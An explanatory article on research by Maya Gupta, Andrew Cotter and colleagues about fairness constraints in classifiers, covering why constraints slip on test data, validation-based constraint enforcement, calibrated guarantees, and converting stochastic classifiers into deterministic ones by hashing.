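# Maya Gupta and colleagues on whether fairness constraints hold on test data

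## Fairness goals as training constraints, and why they slip on new data

Maya Gupta is a machine-learning researcher who was at Google AI when she and several co-authors wrote two papers on classifiers that must meet a numerical fairness requirement. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into yes and no. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, presented at the ICML conference in 2019, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied why a classifier can meet such a requirement in training and fail it afterwards. The other paper, which appeared at NeurIPS the same year, is about a side effect of the usual training methods, which produce classifiers that give some answers at random.

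A developer builds a classifier from examples with known answers, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid, and usually splits these examples into three sets. The developer uses the training data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and the validation data to make other choices, such as how large the model should be. The test data are used for neither, so they show how well the finished classifier will do on new people. If it does well on the training data but noticeably worse on the test data, it has overfitted, meaning that some of the patterns it relies on were peculiar to the people in the training set.

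### From a fairness goal to a constraint

Ordinary training minimizes average error and nothing else, and the result may approve one group of people far less often than another. To rule that out, a developer can state a requirement for each protected group, meaning a set of people who share a trait such as sex or race. Cotter and colleagues write the whole task as

minimize E[ℓ₀(x; θ)] over θ, subject to E[ℓᵢ(x; θ)] ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

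Here x is one person's data, θ is the model's parameters, and E is an average over the whole population. The function ℓ₀ measures error, and each of the m functions ℓᵢ encodes one requirement. The average of ℓᵢ is the constraint violation. The classifier meets the requirement if this number is zero or negative, and otherwise misses it by that amount. Such constraints are data-dependent because compliance depends on the people as well as the model.

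The 80% rule fits this form. In one of their experiments Cotter and colleagues required that each group's rate of positive predictions be at least 80% of the overall rate, which gives the constraint

0.8 × (overall positive rate) − (group's positive rate) ≤ 0

This rule is milder than the American guideline behind it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) quotes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guideline, which compares each group with the group that has the highest rate. If two groups of equal size have rates of 50% and 35% (invented figures), the overall rate is 42.5%. The lower group passes the milder rule because its rate is above 34%, which is 80% of the overall rate. It fails the guideline because it would need 40%, which is 80% of the higher group's rate.

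### How a constraint slips

In another invented example, a lender's training data contain 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority group. The classifier approves 400 people overall and 32 of the 100, so the ratio of approval rates is 32% to 40%, exactly the required 80%, and the violation is zero. On 1,000 new applicants, again with 100 from the group, the classifier approves 400 overall but only 29 from the group. The ratio drops to 72.5%, and the violation is 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.29 = 0.03. This can happen even if the population hasn't changed. With a true approval rate of 32%, the number approved in a group of 100 typically varies by four or five people either way, so a classifier that exactly meets the limit in training will miss it on new data about half the time.

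Overfitting makes matters worse because it consistently makes the constraint look better satisfied in training than it is on new data. Suppose that without the constraint the classifier would approve 28 of the 100. To reach 32, a flexible model can approve just four more people by picking out their odd combinations of features, losing almost no training accuracy. If no new applicant has these combinations, the group's rate falls back to 28% and the overall rate to 39.6%, which makes the ratio about 71%.

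How far a constraint slips depends partly on the complexity of the model, since a richer family of models offers more of these shortcuts. Agarwal and colleagues account for this in their guarantees through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels. For most common model families, their bound on a group's excess violation shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of that group's members in the training data. A small group therefore gets a weak guarantee even in a very large dataset. Adding constraints also raises the chance that at least one will fail. If each of eight constraints had an independent 10% chance of failing on new data, the chance of at least one failure would be 57%.

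### The game between two players

The standard solver up to 2018 treats the constrained problem as a game. Its two players are really two alternating steps of one program, and they work on a single formula, the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = E[ℓ₀(x; θ) + λ₁ℓ₁(x; θ) + … + λₘℓₘ(x; θ)], with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The numbers λᵢ are the constraint weights. One player chooses θ to make L small, and the other chooses λ to make L large. When the classifier violates constraint i, the average of ℓᵢ is positive, so the second player can increase L by raising λᵢ. The violation then adds more to L, and at some point the first player can lower L by giving up a little accuracy to reduce the violation. When the average of ℓᵢ is negative, the classifier more than meets the constraint, and the second player lowers λᵢ towards zero.

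In each round of Agarwal and colleagues' version, the program computes two penalties for every training example, one for predicting yes and one for predicting no. If a group's approval rate is too low, the penalty for yes falls for its members and rises for everyone else. An off-the-shelf classification algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest total penalty, then the program measures the group rates again and adjusts the weights. The rounds stop once neither player could gain more than a small preset amount. On four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people, with a quarter of each held back for testing, the method matched or beat the rival methods, up to statistical uncertainty.

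In this one-dataset approach, both players use the same examples. This is a weakness because if the model meets a constraint by singling out four odd applicants, the measured violation is zero and the weight does not rise. Cotter and colleagues respond with a two-dataset approach, in which the second player measures violations on separate data.

### Why yes-or-no rates need a stand-in

Neural networks and many other models learn by gradient steps. The program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An approval rate doesn't provide a useful gradient. The classifier computes a score f(x) for each person and approves those who score zero or higher, so a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decisions and leaves the rate the same. Occasionally someone's score crosses zero and the rate jumps.

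A proxy constraint replaces the count with a smoother quantity. For a limit on wrongful approvals, Cotter and colleagues use the hinge function max(0, 1 + f(x)) in place of the count, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A person with a score of −0.5 contributes 0.5 where the true count is 0, and a person with a score of 3 contributes 4 where the true count is 1. The hinge is never below the count, so a model that satisfies the proxy also satisfies the original constraint. But the hinge can be much larger than the count, so a solver that enforced only proxies would often give up accuracy unnecessarily.

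Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, avoid this problem by having the first player train on the smooth proxies while the second sets the weights using the original yes-or-no rates. Because the players no longer compete over one formula, one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and an efficient algorithm can't reach the usual kind of equilibrium. The paper instead uses a weaker kind, which still guarantees a nearly optimal solution that nearly meets the constraints.

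### Why the solution is random

The game may not converge to a single classifier. A high weight on a constraint produces a model that overcorrects, the weight then falls, and the next model shifts back. The average over the rounds, however, does converge. There is no obvious way to average two decision trees, but a program can store the classifiers from all the rounds and pick one at random for each prediction. The result is a stochastic classifier, which returns a positive prediction for a given input with some probability.

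Mixing also opens up options that no single model offers. Suppose classifier A violates a constraint by 0.04, while classifier B meets it with 0.06 to spare. Use A for 60% of predictions and B for 40%, and the expected violation is

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × (−0.06) = 0.024 − 0.024 = 0

If A errs on 10% of people and B on 14% (invented rates), the mixture errs on 11.6%. A developer who had to choose one of the two would have to use B, which errs on 14%. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues found the best mixture with a linear program, a standard method for minimizing a weighted sum under linear limits. With m constraints, such a mixture needs at most m + 1 classifiers, so a single constraint needs at most two. The NeurIPS paper is about the practical drawbacks of this randomness.

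### An earlier remedy for one kind of constraint

Cotter and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to improve constraint generalization, which means bringing violations on new data closer to those on the data used to enforce the constraints. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues made that attempt in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), for a requirement called equalized odds. For a lender, equalized odds means that approval rates must be equal across groups among people who would repay a loan, and also equal across groups among people who would not.

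Exact equality is often impractical on a finite sample. If one group has two people who would repay and another has three, the possible approval rates for these people are 0, ½ and 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 in the second. The rates match only when the classifier approves all of them or none of them. Woodworth and colleagues therefore aim for approximate equality. They train a predictor on half the data under a loose version of the constraint, then use the other half to fit a correction that randomly changes some answers, based only on the predictor's answer and the person's group. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020), which adapts the same scheme, shows that the correction needs only two probabilities per group, one for each answer the predictor can give.

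A hypothetical predictor approves loans for 80% of the men who would repay and 20% of the men who would not. For women, the rates are 70% and 30%. Randomly reversing one in six of its decisions for men changes their rates to 70% and 30%. The rates then match because the predictions for men have become as inaccurate as those for women.

The second half of the data is used to set only a few numbers, so the fairness guarantee does not depend on how complicated the original predictor was. But correction alone can produce a fair predictor that is needlessly inaccurate. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature. Ordinary training then uses group membership alone, and the only fair correction left is to give everyone the same answer, which is wrong half the time. A predictor based on the other feature would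 have been fair and accurate. The first step includes a constraint to avoid this problem.

Cotter and colleagues point out that the scheme depends on a special property of equalized odds, which is that adjusting a few numbers can make any classifier satisfy it without ruining the classifier. Other constraints lack this property. Suppose a classifier must find at least 95% of the actual positives in a group but finds only 85%. A random correction would have to turn two thirds of its refusals into approvals, which would also approve most of the people it had rightly refused.

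### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), Laakom, Chen and colleagues tested whether neural networks are less fair on test data than on training data. Their main dataset was COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years. For each training-set size n, they drew 21 samples of 2n people and split each sample into training and test halves 50 times, giving 1,050 runs. They compared plain training with methods that add a penalty for unfairness to the loss. Every method showed a gap between training and test fairness, most clearly when data were scarce. Compared with plain training, some penalties narrowed the gap slightly, while others widened it, in some cases doubling it.

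The table shows the difference between the two groups' average predictions on test data for three of the penalty methods. DiffDP penalizes that difference directly, while the other two penalize statistical dependence between predictions and group membership.

| Method and trait | n = 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP, gender | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
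| DiffDP, race | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| HSIC, gender | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, race | 0.088 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Prejudice Remover, gender | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| Prejudice Remover, race | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.151 |

The DiffDP rows look like overfitting, since the difference at least halves with more data. The Prejudice Remover rows hardly change, which suggests that this method leaves much of the difference in place during training. All three methods use fixed penalties, not constraints with adjustable weights, so the experiment applies to the two-player solvers only by analogy.

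Laakom and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss of fairness that is smallest, for a given amount of data, when the two groups are equally large. They therefore drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 examples and gender as the trait, DiffDP's test difference fell from 0.026 to 0.003. They describe the improvement as a consistent order of magnitude, but in their own results Prejudice Remover's difference fell only from 0.136 to 0.126.

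Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, proved a condition under which fairness does carry over. For two groups with population shares p₀ and p₁, and n training examples, the expected distance between the difference in average predictions on the training data and the difference in the population is at most

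(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √((κ + log 2) / 2n)

κ is an upper limit on how much information the trained model carries about the features and group labels of its training examples. The bound goes to zero only if κ grows more slowly than the number of training examples, n, and neither group's share of them approaches zero. With κ = 1, keeping the bound below 0.05 takes about 5,400 examples if the two groups are equal in size, and about 41,800 if they are split 10–90.

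If a developer checks group-by-group scores after each update and keeps the best-looking version, the information from every check adds up and counts against κ. A model that reveals little about group membership does not necessarily have a low κ, because it can still memorize everyone's other features and overfit its fairness score that way. κ is also difficult to use in practice. Laakom and colleagues, who prove a similar bound, warn that information measured on a network's weights is hard to compute and can make the bound too loose to be useful.

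## Enforcing the constraints on separate data

Cotter and colleagues treat the constraint weights like hyperparameters, the settings, such as model size, that developers choose on validation data. Their program fits the model's parameters on a training sample and sets the weights on an independent validation sample. Woodworth and colleagues had split the data for equalized odds alone, and this approach extends the idea to data-dependent constraints in general.

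A neural network may have millions of parameters, but there is only about one weight per constraint, so the weights have little room to fit the peculiarities of the validation sample. The lender's model, for example, met the 80% rule by picking out four applicants with odd combinations of features. If the validation sample contains nobody like them, the group's approval rate there is still 28%, the measured violation is about 0.037, and the weight rises. Later models have to raise the group's approval rate in a way that carries over to other people. The weights can still overfit somewhat, as any hyperparameter can.

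### One round of the algorithm

Cotter and colleagues give several versions. Algorithm 1, which makes the fewest assumptions about the model, uses a weight λ₀ for the error and weights λ₁ to λₘ for the m constraints. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Each round has four steps.

1. The program rounds the current weights to the nearest point on a fixed grid.
2. An optimizer finds the θ that minimizes the average of λ₀ℓ₀(x; θ) + λ₁ℓ̃₁(x; θ) + … + λₘℓ̃ₘ(x; θ) over the training sample, where ℓ̃ᵢ is the smooth proxy for constraint i.
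3. The program runs the resulting model on the validation sample and measures how far it violates each of the original yes-or-no constraints.
4. The program shifts weight towards the constraints that the model violates, and away from those it meets with room to spare.

Suppose there is one constraint, both weights start at 0.5, and the model violates the constraint by 0.03 on the validation sample. With a step size of 10 (an invented value), the update multiplies the constraint's weight by e^(10 × 0.03 × 0.5), or about 1.16. After rescaling, the constraint's weight is 0.54 and the weight on error is 0.46, so the next model gives up a little more accuracy to reduce the violation.

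The program derives the weights from a table of (m + 1) × (m + 1) numbers. This ensures that, over all the rounds, no fixed rule for moving weight from one item to another would have done much better. The program then produces a stochastic classifier, which picks the model from each round with a probability proportional to λ₀ in that round. It therefore picks models less often if they come from rounds in which the constraints had most of the weight.

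The player choosing θ now minimizes an average over the training sample, while the player choosing λ maximizes λ₁ℓ₁ + … + λₘℓₘ averaged over the validation sample. A change to the model can lower the first average without changing the second, so the game is no longer zero-sum (one player's gain need not be the other's loss). Proxy constraints had already caused this problem, and Cotter and colleagues solve it again with the same weaker kind of equilibrium.

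### What the guarantee covers

Let G be a limit on the gap between a violation measured on the validation sample and the true violation in the population, for every model the program finds and every constraint. For Algorithm 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G < B × √[(m ln(10C/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)]

Here n is the number of validation examples and ε measures how precisely the program solves the game. B is the width of the range of a constraint function ℓᵢ, and C is the largest absolute value of the error function or any proxy.

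The model's complexity does not appear in this formula because the weights are restricted to a grid. The optimizer uses only the training sample and always returns the same model for the same weights, so the training sample determines one candidate model for each grid point before the validation sample is used. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits how much an average over n fresh examples is likely to differ from the population average, and the proof adds up the probabilities of failure over all the candidates. With four constraints, ε = 0.01 and C = 1, there may be a trillion candidates, but only the logarithm of that number, about 28, enters the bound.

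If B is also 1 and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.032 for 16,280 validation examples, half the training data in Adult. Adult is a census dataset used in the experiments. For 2,055 examples, half the training data in COMPAS, the bound is about 0.089. With eight constraints instead of four, the Adult bound would rise only to 0.043.

Real group constraints have wider ranges. Expressing a group's approval rate as an average over everyone requires dividing each member's contribution to ℓᵢ by the group's share of the population. Under the 80% rule, for a group that makes up 10% of the population, ℓᵢ equals 0.8 for an approved non-member and 0.8 − 10 = −9.2 for an approved member, so B is 10 and the bound for Adult is at least 0.32. This bound is too loose to certify a classifier, but the formula still shows which quantities matter.

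A small G also doesn't mean that the classifier meets its constraints, only that the validation sample gives a fair picture of how far it misses them. The guarantee on the true violation is

true violation ≤ ε/λ̄₀ + G

where λ̄₀ is the average weight on error over all the rounds. If the constraints are impossible to meet, they take nearly all the weight, λ̄₀ approaches zero and the guarantee becomes empty. Cotter and colleagues show that λ̄₀ stays well above zero if some model meets every constraint with enough room to spare. How much room is enough depends partly on how well the model family generalizes from the training sample, so complexity does matter here. It also affects the guarantee on accuracy.

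Theorem 1, which covers Algorithm 1, assumes an idealized optimizer that comes within a known distance of the best possible θ for any weights. No practical method guarantees this for neural networks. With four constraints, ε = 0.01 and violations no larger than 1, the theorem also requires about 322,000 rounds, each with a complete fit of the model.

Theorem 2 replaces the optimizer with ordinary gradient descent, but it requires the error and proxy functions to be strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this. The theorem's bound on G also requires constraint functions that change gradually with θ, whereas an exact yes-or-no count jumps. Both theorems assume that the training, validation and future data come from the same distribution, so neither guarantee holds for a lender whose applicants change.

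### Simpler algorithms and shrinking

The experiments use two simpler algorithms that neither theorem covers. Algorithm 3 updates the model and the weights together in small steps instead of refitting the model in every round. Algorithm 4 does the same with the ordinary Lagrangian, adding proxies and a second dataset.

Each run stores 100 models at even intervals, and a procedure called shrinking then looks for the best way to mix them. It uses each model's error on the training data and constraint violations on the validation data. A linear program chooses the probability of using each model to minimize the average error while keeping every average violation within a common limit. A bisection search sets this limit to the smallest nonnegative value that some mixture can achieve.

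The procedure needs at most m + 1 of the models because a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the region of allowed mixtures. With m limits on violations, plus the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, a corner has at most m + 1 probabilities above zero. With four constraints, the procedure therefore keeps at most five of the 100 models.

### Tests on simulated and real data

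Cotter and colleagues first built a task on which classifiers easily overfit. They drew 1,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds and trained classifiers to tell which cloud each point came from, with a recall (the share of actual positives found) of at least 97%. Each point's features were its closeness to 1,000 reference points, and a parameter σ set how quickly closeness faded with distance. As σ approaches zero, even a linear model effectively uses only the nearest reference point, so it overfits badly.

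Gupta and colleagues split the points equally into training, validation and test sets and averaged the results over ten runs. The two-dataset approach consistently came closer to the recall target on test data but was slightly less accurate. Its advantage in meeting the target was largest for a neural network with 100 hidden units and smallest for the linear model.

The four real datasets posed different problems:

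- Communities and Crime: a linear model predicts whether a community has a high crime rate. The constraints cover eight sets of communities, defined by whether their Asian, Black, Hispanic and White population shares are low or high, and no set's false positive rate may exceed the overall rate.
- Business Entity Resolution: a model built from lookup tables predicts whether two descriptions in Google's private data refer to the same business. It has 19 constraints, including a recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries.
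- Adult: a neural network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, under the 80% rule for Black people, White people, women and men.
- COMPAS: a neural network predicts reoffending. Among people who did reoffend, the rate of positive predictions for each of the same four groups may be at most 5% higher than the overall rate.

For the two-dataset runs, Gupta and colleagues randomly split the training data in half and averaged the results over 100 splits. In the one-dataset baseline, both players used all the training data, so the two approaches had the same total number of examples. The table shows test results for Algorithm 3 and for a model trained without constraints. The violation shown is for the most violated constraint in each run.

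| Dataset | Error, unconstrained | Violation, unconstrained | Error, one dataset | Violation, one dataset | Error, two datasets | Violation, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.142 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.022 | 0.199 | −0.008 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0.156 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.221 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.353 | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.004 |

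The effect of the second dataset is clearest on COMPAS. Without constraints, the network violated the requirement by only 0.004 on its training data but by 0.046 on test data. The one-dataset solver therefore had almost nothing to correct, and its test violation was still 0.038. With a separate validation sample, the solver could detect the violation and reduce it to 0.004 on test data.

On Business Entity Resolution, the solver couldn't meet all 19 constraints even on the data it used to enforce them. The violation on that data was 0.026 with one dataset and 0.040 with two. Separate data can bring test violations closer to validation violations, but this helps little when the validation violations are too high.

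Algorithm 4 gave similar results on Adult and COMPAS but less favourable ones on Communities and Crime. There, the one-dataset version missed the constraints by only 0.001 on test data. Splitting the data lowered the violation to −0.012, which was further than the constraints required, but raised the error from 0.181 to 0.195.

On the three datasets where Algorithm 3 reduced the violation, error rose by between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points. Some of this increase may come from actually meeting the constraint, and some probably comes from fitting the model on half as many examples. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Cotter and colleagues also chose neural networks more complex than Adult and COMPAS needed, because such networks overfit. A developer with a simpler model or far more data can expect a smaller benefit.

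Small average violations remain on Adult and COMPAS. Some of this may be sampling noise, since the largest of four noisy measurements tends to be above zero even when each is centred on zero. The averages also don't show how often individual runs broke a constraint. Even on Communities and Crime, where the average was −0.008, a substantial share of runs could have done so.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) provides more recent evidence that held-out data matter, using a different kind of method that adjusts the decisions of a finished model. It covers 14 combinations of model and subject area in which groups' rates of positive predictions initially differed by more than 0.2. The adjustment reduced disparity in nine of them. Each of the five failures reversed under one of two checks, requiring a minimum group size or fitting the decision thresholds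 on held-out data.

### Choosing the probability of a violation

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2022) object in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that splitting the data does not let users precisely control the probability of a violation. For example, a bank that wants to be 95% sure its classifier will satisfy a fairness rule cannot set that level in the two-dataset algorithm.

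They prove that a classifier trained to meet a binding constraint on a large sample violates it in the population about half the time, as in the lender example. A constraint is binding if accuracy would improve without it. If the errors on four binding constraints are independent, all four hold in the population about 6% of the time.

Their remedy is a stricter constraint on the sample. The classifier must meet the requirement under every reweighting of the training examples that stays within a small statistical distance of equal weights. In large samples, this is nearly the same as requiring

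(average of g) + z × s/√n ≤ 0

where g is the constraint function, s is its standard deviation across the n examples, and z comes from the normal distribution. Setting z to 0 gives a 50% chance of meeting the constraint, 0.253 gives 60%, and 1.645 gives 95%. Suppose a classifier must find at least 95% of actual positives, and the sample contains 1,000 of them. For 95% confidence, it would have to find about 96% of those in the sample.

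A developer could add this margin directly, but the resulting constraint would usually be non-convex, and so harder to optimize, even if the original was convex. The reweighting version avoids this problem and doesn't require a separate estimate of s. With several constraints, the developer also has to estimate how their errors are correlated, because this affects the chance that all of them hold.

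Xue and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset with logistic regression, capping the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions at values from 0.01 to 0.05. They treated the full dataset as the population and drew random training samples half its size, so they could check every classifier against the true rates. Over 100 replicates, the ordinary method met the constraint about half the time. When they set their own method to meet it 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of the time, it did so about as often as intended.

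They report that moving from the ordinary method to the 95% target brings a "2% increase in error rate". The increase appears to be relative, or about 0.3 percentage points, because the error axis of their plot has marks only from 15.6% to 16.4%, a range too small for an increase of two percentage points.

The 2019 bound could also provide a margin. With loss ranges of 1, a developer who kept all four constraints at −0.032 or below on half of Adult would have at least a 95% chance of meeting them in the population. But that margin is far larger than necessary if the large-sample theory holds. Xue and colleagues' formula gives a margin of at most about 0.006 with all 32,561 training examples and a 1.25% chance of failure for each constraint.

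The smaller margin depends on stronger assumptions. Xue and colleagues' result holds in the limit of large samples and requires twice-differentiable functions and a unique best θ. Yes-or-no rates are not differentiable, so the Adult test used a smooth substitute to train the model. Neural networks generally have no unique best θ, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Large-sample theory is also least dependable for models like the COMPAS network in Cotter and colleagues' experiments, which has about 1,700 parameters and only 4,110 training examples. Cotter and colleagues' bound on G for Algorithm 1 holds for any sample size and any model, if the idealized optimizer exists.

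The supplement to Xue and colleagues' paper adds the two-dataset approach as a baseline on the Adult dataset and on records of credit-card defaults.

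## Turning a randomized classifier into a fixed one

Even after shrinking, a solver's answer is often a stochastic classifier, which picks a model at random for every prediction. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta write in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that such a classifier is hard to debug and test, since a wrong answer may not recur when an engineer reruns the same case. They add that it makes a production system more complicated and that some practitioners object to it on ethical grounds.

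In some settings a stochastic classifier fails at its job. If a spam filter rejects each spam message with a probability of 99%, a spammer who sends 100 identical copies has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. With 300 copies, the chance is 95%. A fixed filter would treat all the copies alike, so if it rejected the first one, it would reject the rest.

All the algorithms the three researchers knew of with a theoretical guarantee for such constrained problems return randomized classifiers. So they looked for ways to convert these into fixed classifiers after training, which is called derandomization.

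### What the fixed classifier has to match

Let f(x) be the probability that the stochastic classifier outputs yes for input x. A fixed classifier always gives the same input the same answer, yes or no, so it can't reproduce a probability of 0.3 for one person. Cotter and colleagues instead ask that it match the stochastic classifier on a chosen list of rate metrics. A rate metric is an average of yes-or-no outcomes over a set of people, such as a group's false positive rate. The list would normally include the quantity training minimized and every rate it constrained.

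Even this is sometimes impossible. Their Theorem 1 shows that, for any fixed classifier, some rate metric over the group can be off by at least

max over x of Pr(x) × min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}

where Pr(x) is the share of the group whose features are exactly x. If 20% of a group have identical records and the stochastic classifier accepts them half the time, the error is at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. To see why, suppose these people are the group's only true positives, and let the metric be the share of the group that the classifier correctly accepts. The stochastic classifier scores 0.10. A fixed classifier has to accept all of these people or none, so it scores 0.20 or 0. It could still match the group's overall positive rate by accepting more or fewer of the others, but it can't match every metric.

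The lower bound is small if no record is common, or if f(x) is close to 0 or 1 for the common records.

### Why a cut-off of one half can fail

The standard conversion, thresholding, outputs yes whenever f(x) is above one half. This would minimize the average error if f(x) were the true probability that yes is the right answer. But in a mixture from a constrained solver, f(x) is the combined probability of the models that predict yes, and the solver set those probabilities to balance error against the constraints.

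Cotter and colleagues prove that thresholding changes a rate metric by at most the average of min{f(x), 1 − f(x)} over the people the metric covers. This bound is small only when f(x) is near 0 or 1 for most of them. If f(x) = 0.51 for everyone, the bound is 0.49, and thresholding raises the positive rate by that full amount, from the stochastic classifier's 51% to 100%.

Thresholding can also bring back a constraint violation that the mixture had removed. The earlier mixture of classifier A (60%) and classifier B (40%) had a violation of zero, although A alone violates the constraint by 0.04. When A predicts yes, f(x) is at least 0.6, and when A predicts no, it is at most 0.4. The thresholded classifier therefore always makes the same prediction as A, so it also violates the constraint by 0.04. With more models, thresholding is a weighted majority vote.

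### Hashing

The alternative is to give different people different cut-offs, in a way that looks random but never changes. The program does this in four steps.

1. It assigns the input x to a cluster, π(x). In the simplest version each distinct input is its own cluster, though a developer can also group similar inputs together.
2. It applies a hash function h, a fixed formula that scrambles its input, to turn the cluster into a whole number from 1 to k.
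3. It converts that number into a cut-off between 0 and 1.
4. It compares f(x) with the cut-off.

The resulting classifier is

f̂(x) = 1 if f(x) ≥ (2h(π(x)) − 1) / 2k, and 0 otherwise

With k = 10, the possible cut-offs are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Suppose two applicants both have f(x) = 0.51. If the first applicant's features hash to 4, the cut-off is 0.35 and the answer is yes. If the second applicant's features hash to 8, the cut-off is 0.75 and the answer is no. Each applicant gets the same answer every time they apply with the same features. Over many applicants with f(x) = 0.51, about half are accepted, and a larger k brings the share closer to 51%.

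The developer draws h at random once from a family of functions. The family must be pairwise independent, meaning that for any two different clusters, all k² pairs of numbers are equally likely, so knowing one cluster's number doesn't help predict another's. A textbook example numbers the clusters from 0 and uses h(c) = 1 + ((a × c + b) mod k), where k is a prime at least as large as the number of clusters. The developer draws a and b at random from 0 to k − 1.

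Theorem 3 limits the error for m rate metrics at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of h, each metric changes by less than

1/2k + √[(m/δ) × Σ P(c)² × (1/2k + v(c))]

The sum runs over all clusters. P(c) is the share of people covered by the metric who fall in cluster c, and v(c) is the average of f(x)(1 − f(x)) among them. The terms with k come from rounding the cut-offs to k values, and they vanish as k grows. The rest has the form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity is far from its mean. Pairwise independence is enough because the variances of the clusters' errors then add up.

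Suppose f(x) = 0.51 for everyone, the people fall into 10,000 clusters of equal size, and k is very large. The sum is then 10,000 × (1/10,000)² × 0.2499, or about 0.000025. With four metrics and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(80 × 0.000025), or just under 0.045. Thresholding is off by 0.49 in this case, regardless of the number of clusters.

The bound is looser for small groups. If a group occupies only 100 equal clusters, the same calculation gives 0.45, which is nearly useless. The typical error is much smaller than the bound, about 0.05 for 100 clusters and 0.005 for 10,000. But a hashed classifier repeats the same error every time it is used, while a stochastic classifier's errors average out over repeated use.

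The theorem also covers only the distance between the fixed classifier and the stochastic one. If the stochastic classifier overfitted its constraints and violates them on new people, a fixed classifier that closely matches it will violate them too.

### Tests on six datasets

Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on the four real datasets from the ICML paper and on two others, Law School and Wiki Toxicity. The Law School task is to predict which students will pass the bar exam, and the Wiki Toxicity task is to recognize acceptable comments on Wikipedia's talk pages. Each dataset had one protected group, such as Black students in Law School. For hashing, they used 2¹²⁸ clusters and 2³² possible cut-offs.

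The first task was to match ROC curves. An ROC curve shows how a model's true positive rate rises with its false positive rate as the developer lowers the cut-off on its scores. The solver maximized the sum of the true positive rates at false positive rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. At each point, the protected group's true positive rate had to be within 0.01 of the overall rate. The problem had 24 constraints, and the solver returned mixtures of three to five classifiers.

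The second task was regression, in which a model predicts a number. The researchers divided the range of predictions into ten bins and used 20 constraints to require the protected group's share in each bin to be within 0.01 of the overall share. The solver minimized squared error subject to these constraints. Thresholding doesn't apply to numerical predictions, so the researchers compared hashing with averaging the predictions of all the models in the mixture.

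The table shows how far each fixed classifier was from the randomized one on test data. The first number is the gap in the quantity being optimized, and the number in brackets is the largest gap in the fairness measure.

| Dataset | ROC curves, thresholding | ROC curves, hashing | Histograms, averaging | Histograms, hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.012 (0.03) | 0.004 (0.01) | 0.001 (0.02) | 0.000 (0.03) |
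| COMPAS | 0.002 (0.00) | 0.005 (0.03) | 0.069 (0.06) | 0.004 (0.06) |
| Law School | 0.099 (0.11) | 0.001 (0.03) | 0.262 (0.02) | 0.002 (0.01) |
| Adult | 0.005 (0.03) | 0.002 (0.01) | 0.003 (0.01) | 0.000 (0.01) |
| Wiki Toxicity | 0.024 (0.03) | 0.004 (0.01) | 0.023 (0.09) | 0.001 (0.01) |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0.014 (0.01) | 0.001 (0.02) | 0.090 (0.08) | 0.013 (0.07) |

Hashing stayed closer to the optimized quantity in every comparison except ROC matching on COMPAS, where thresholding did slightly better. Its advantage on the fairness measure was less consistent. On Law School, where the constraint allowed a difference of only 0.01 between Black students' true positive rate and the overall rate, thresholding shifted that difference by up to 0.11 and hashing by up to 0.03. On the COMPAS histograms, hashing and averaging were equally far off.

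These numbers measure how closely a fixed version matches the stochastic classifier, not how fair or accurate it is, so a fixed version that improved on the original would also show a gap. This must have happened with averaging, because the squared error of an average prediction is never higher than the average squared error of the individual predictions. The Law School gap of 0.262 therefore means that averaging made the predictions more accurate. But averaging can damage the spread of predictions. If two equally likely models give someone 0.2 and 0.8, the average puts that person in a middle bin that neither model chose. On Wiki Toxicity, averaging shifted the fairness measure by up to 0.09.

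A developer could avoid conversion by using the best single model from the solver's rounds. In the ROC experiments, however, the stochastic mixtures violated the constraints much less than the best single models did. On Law School, the hashed classifier followed the mixture's matched curves much more closely than the best single model did. The researchers released their code in Google Research's GitHub repository.

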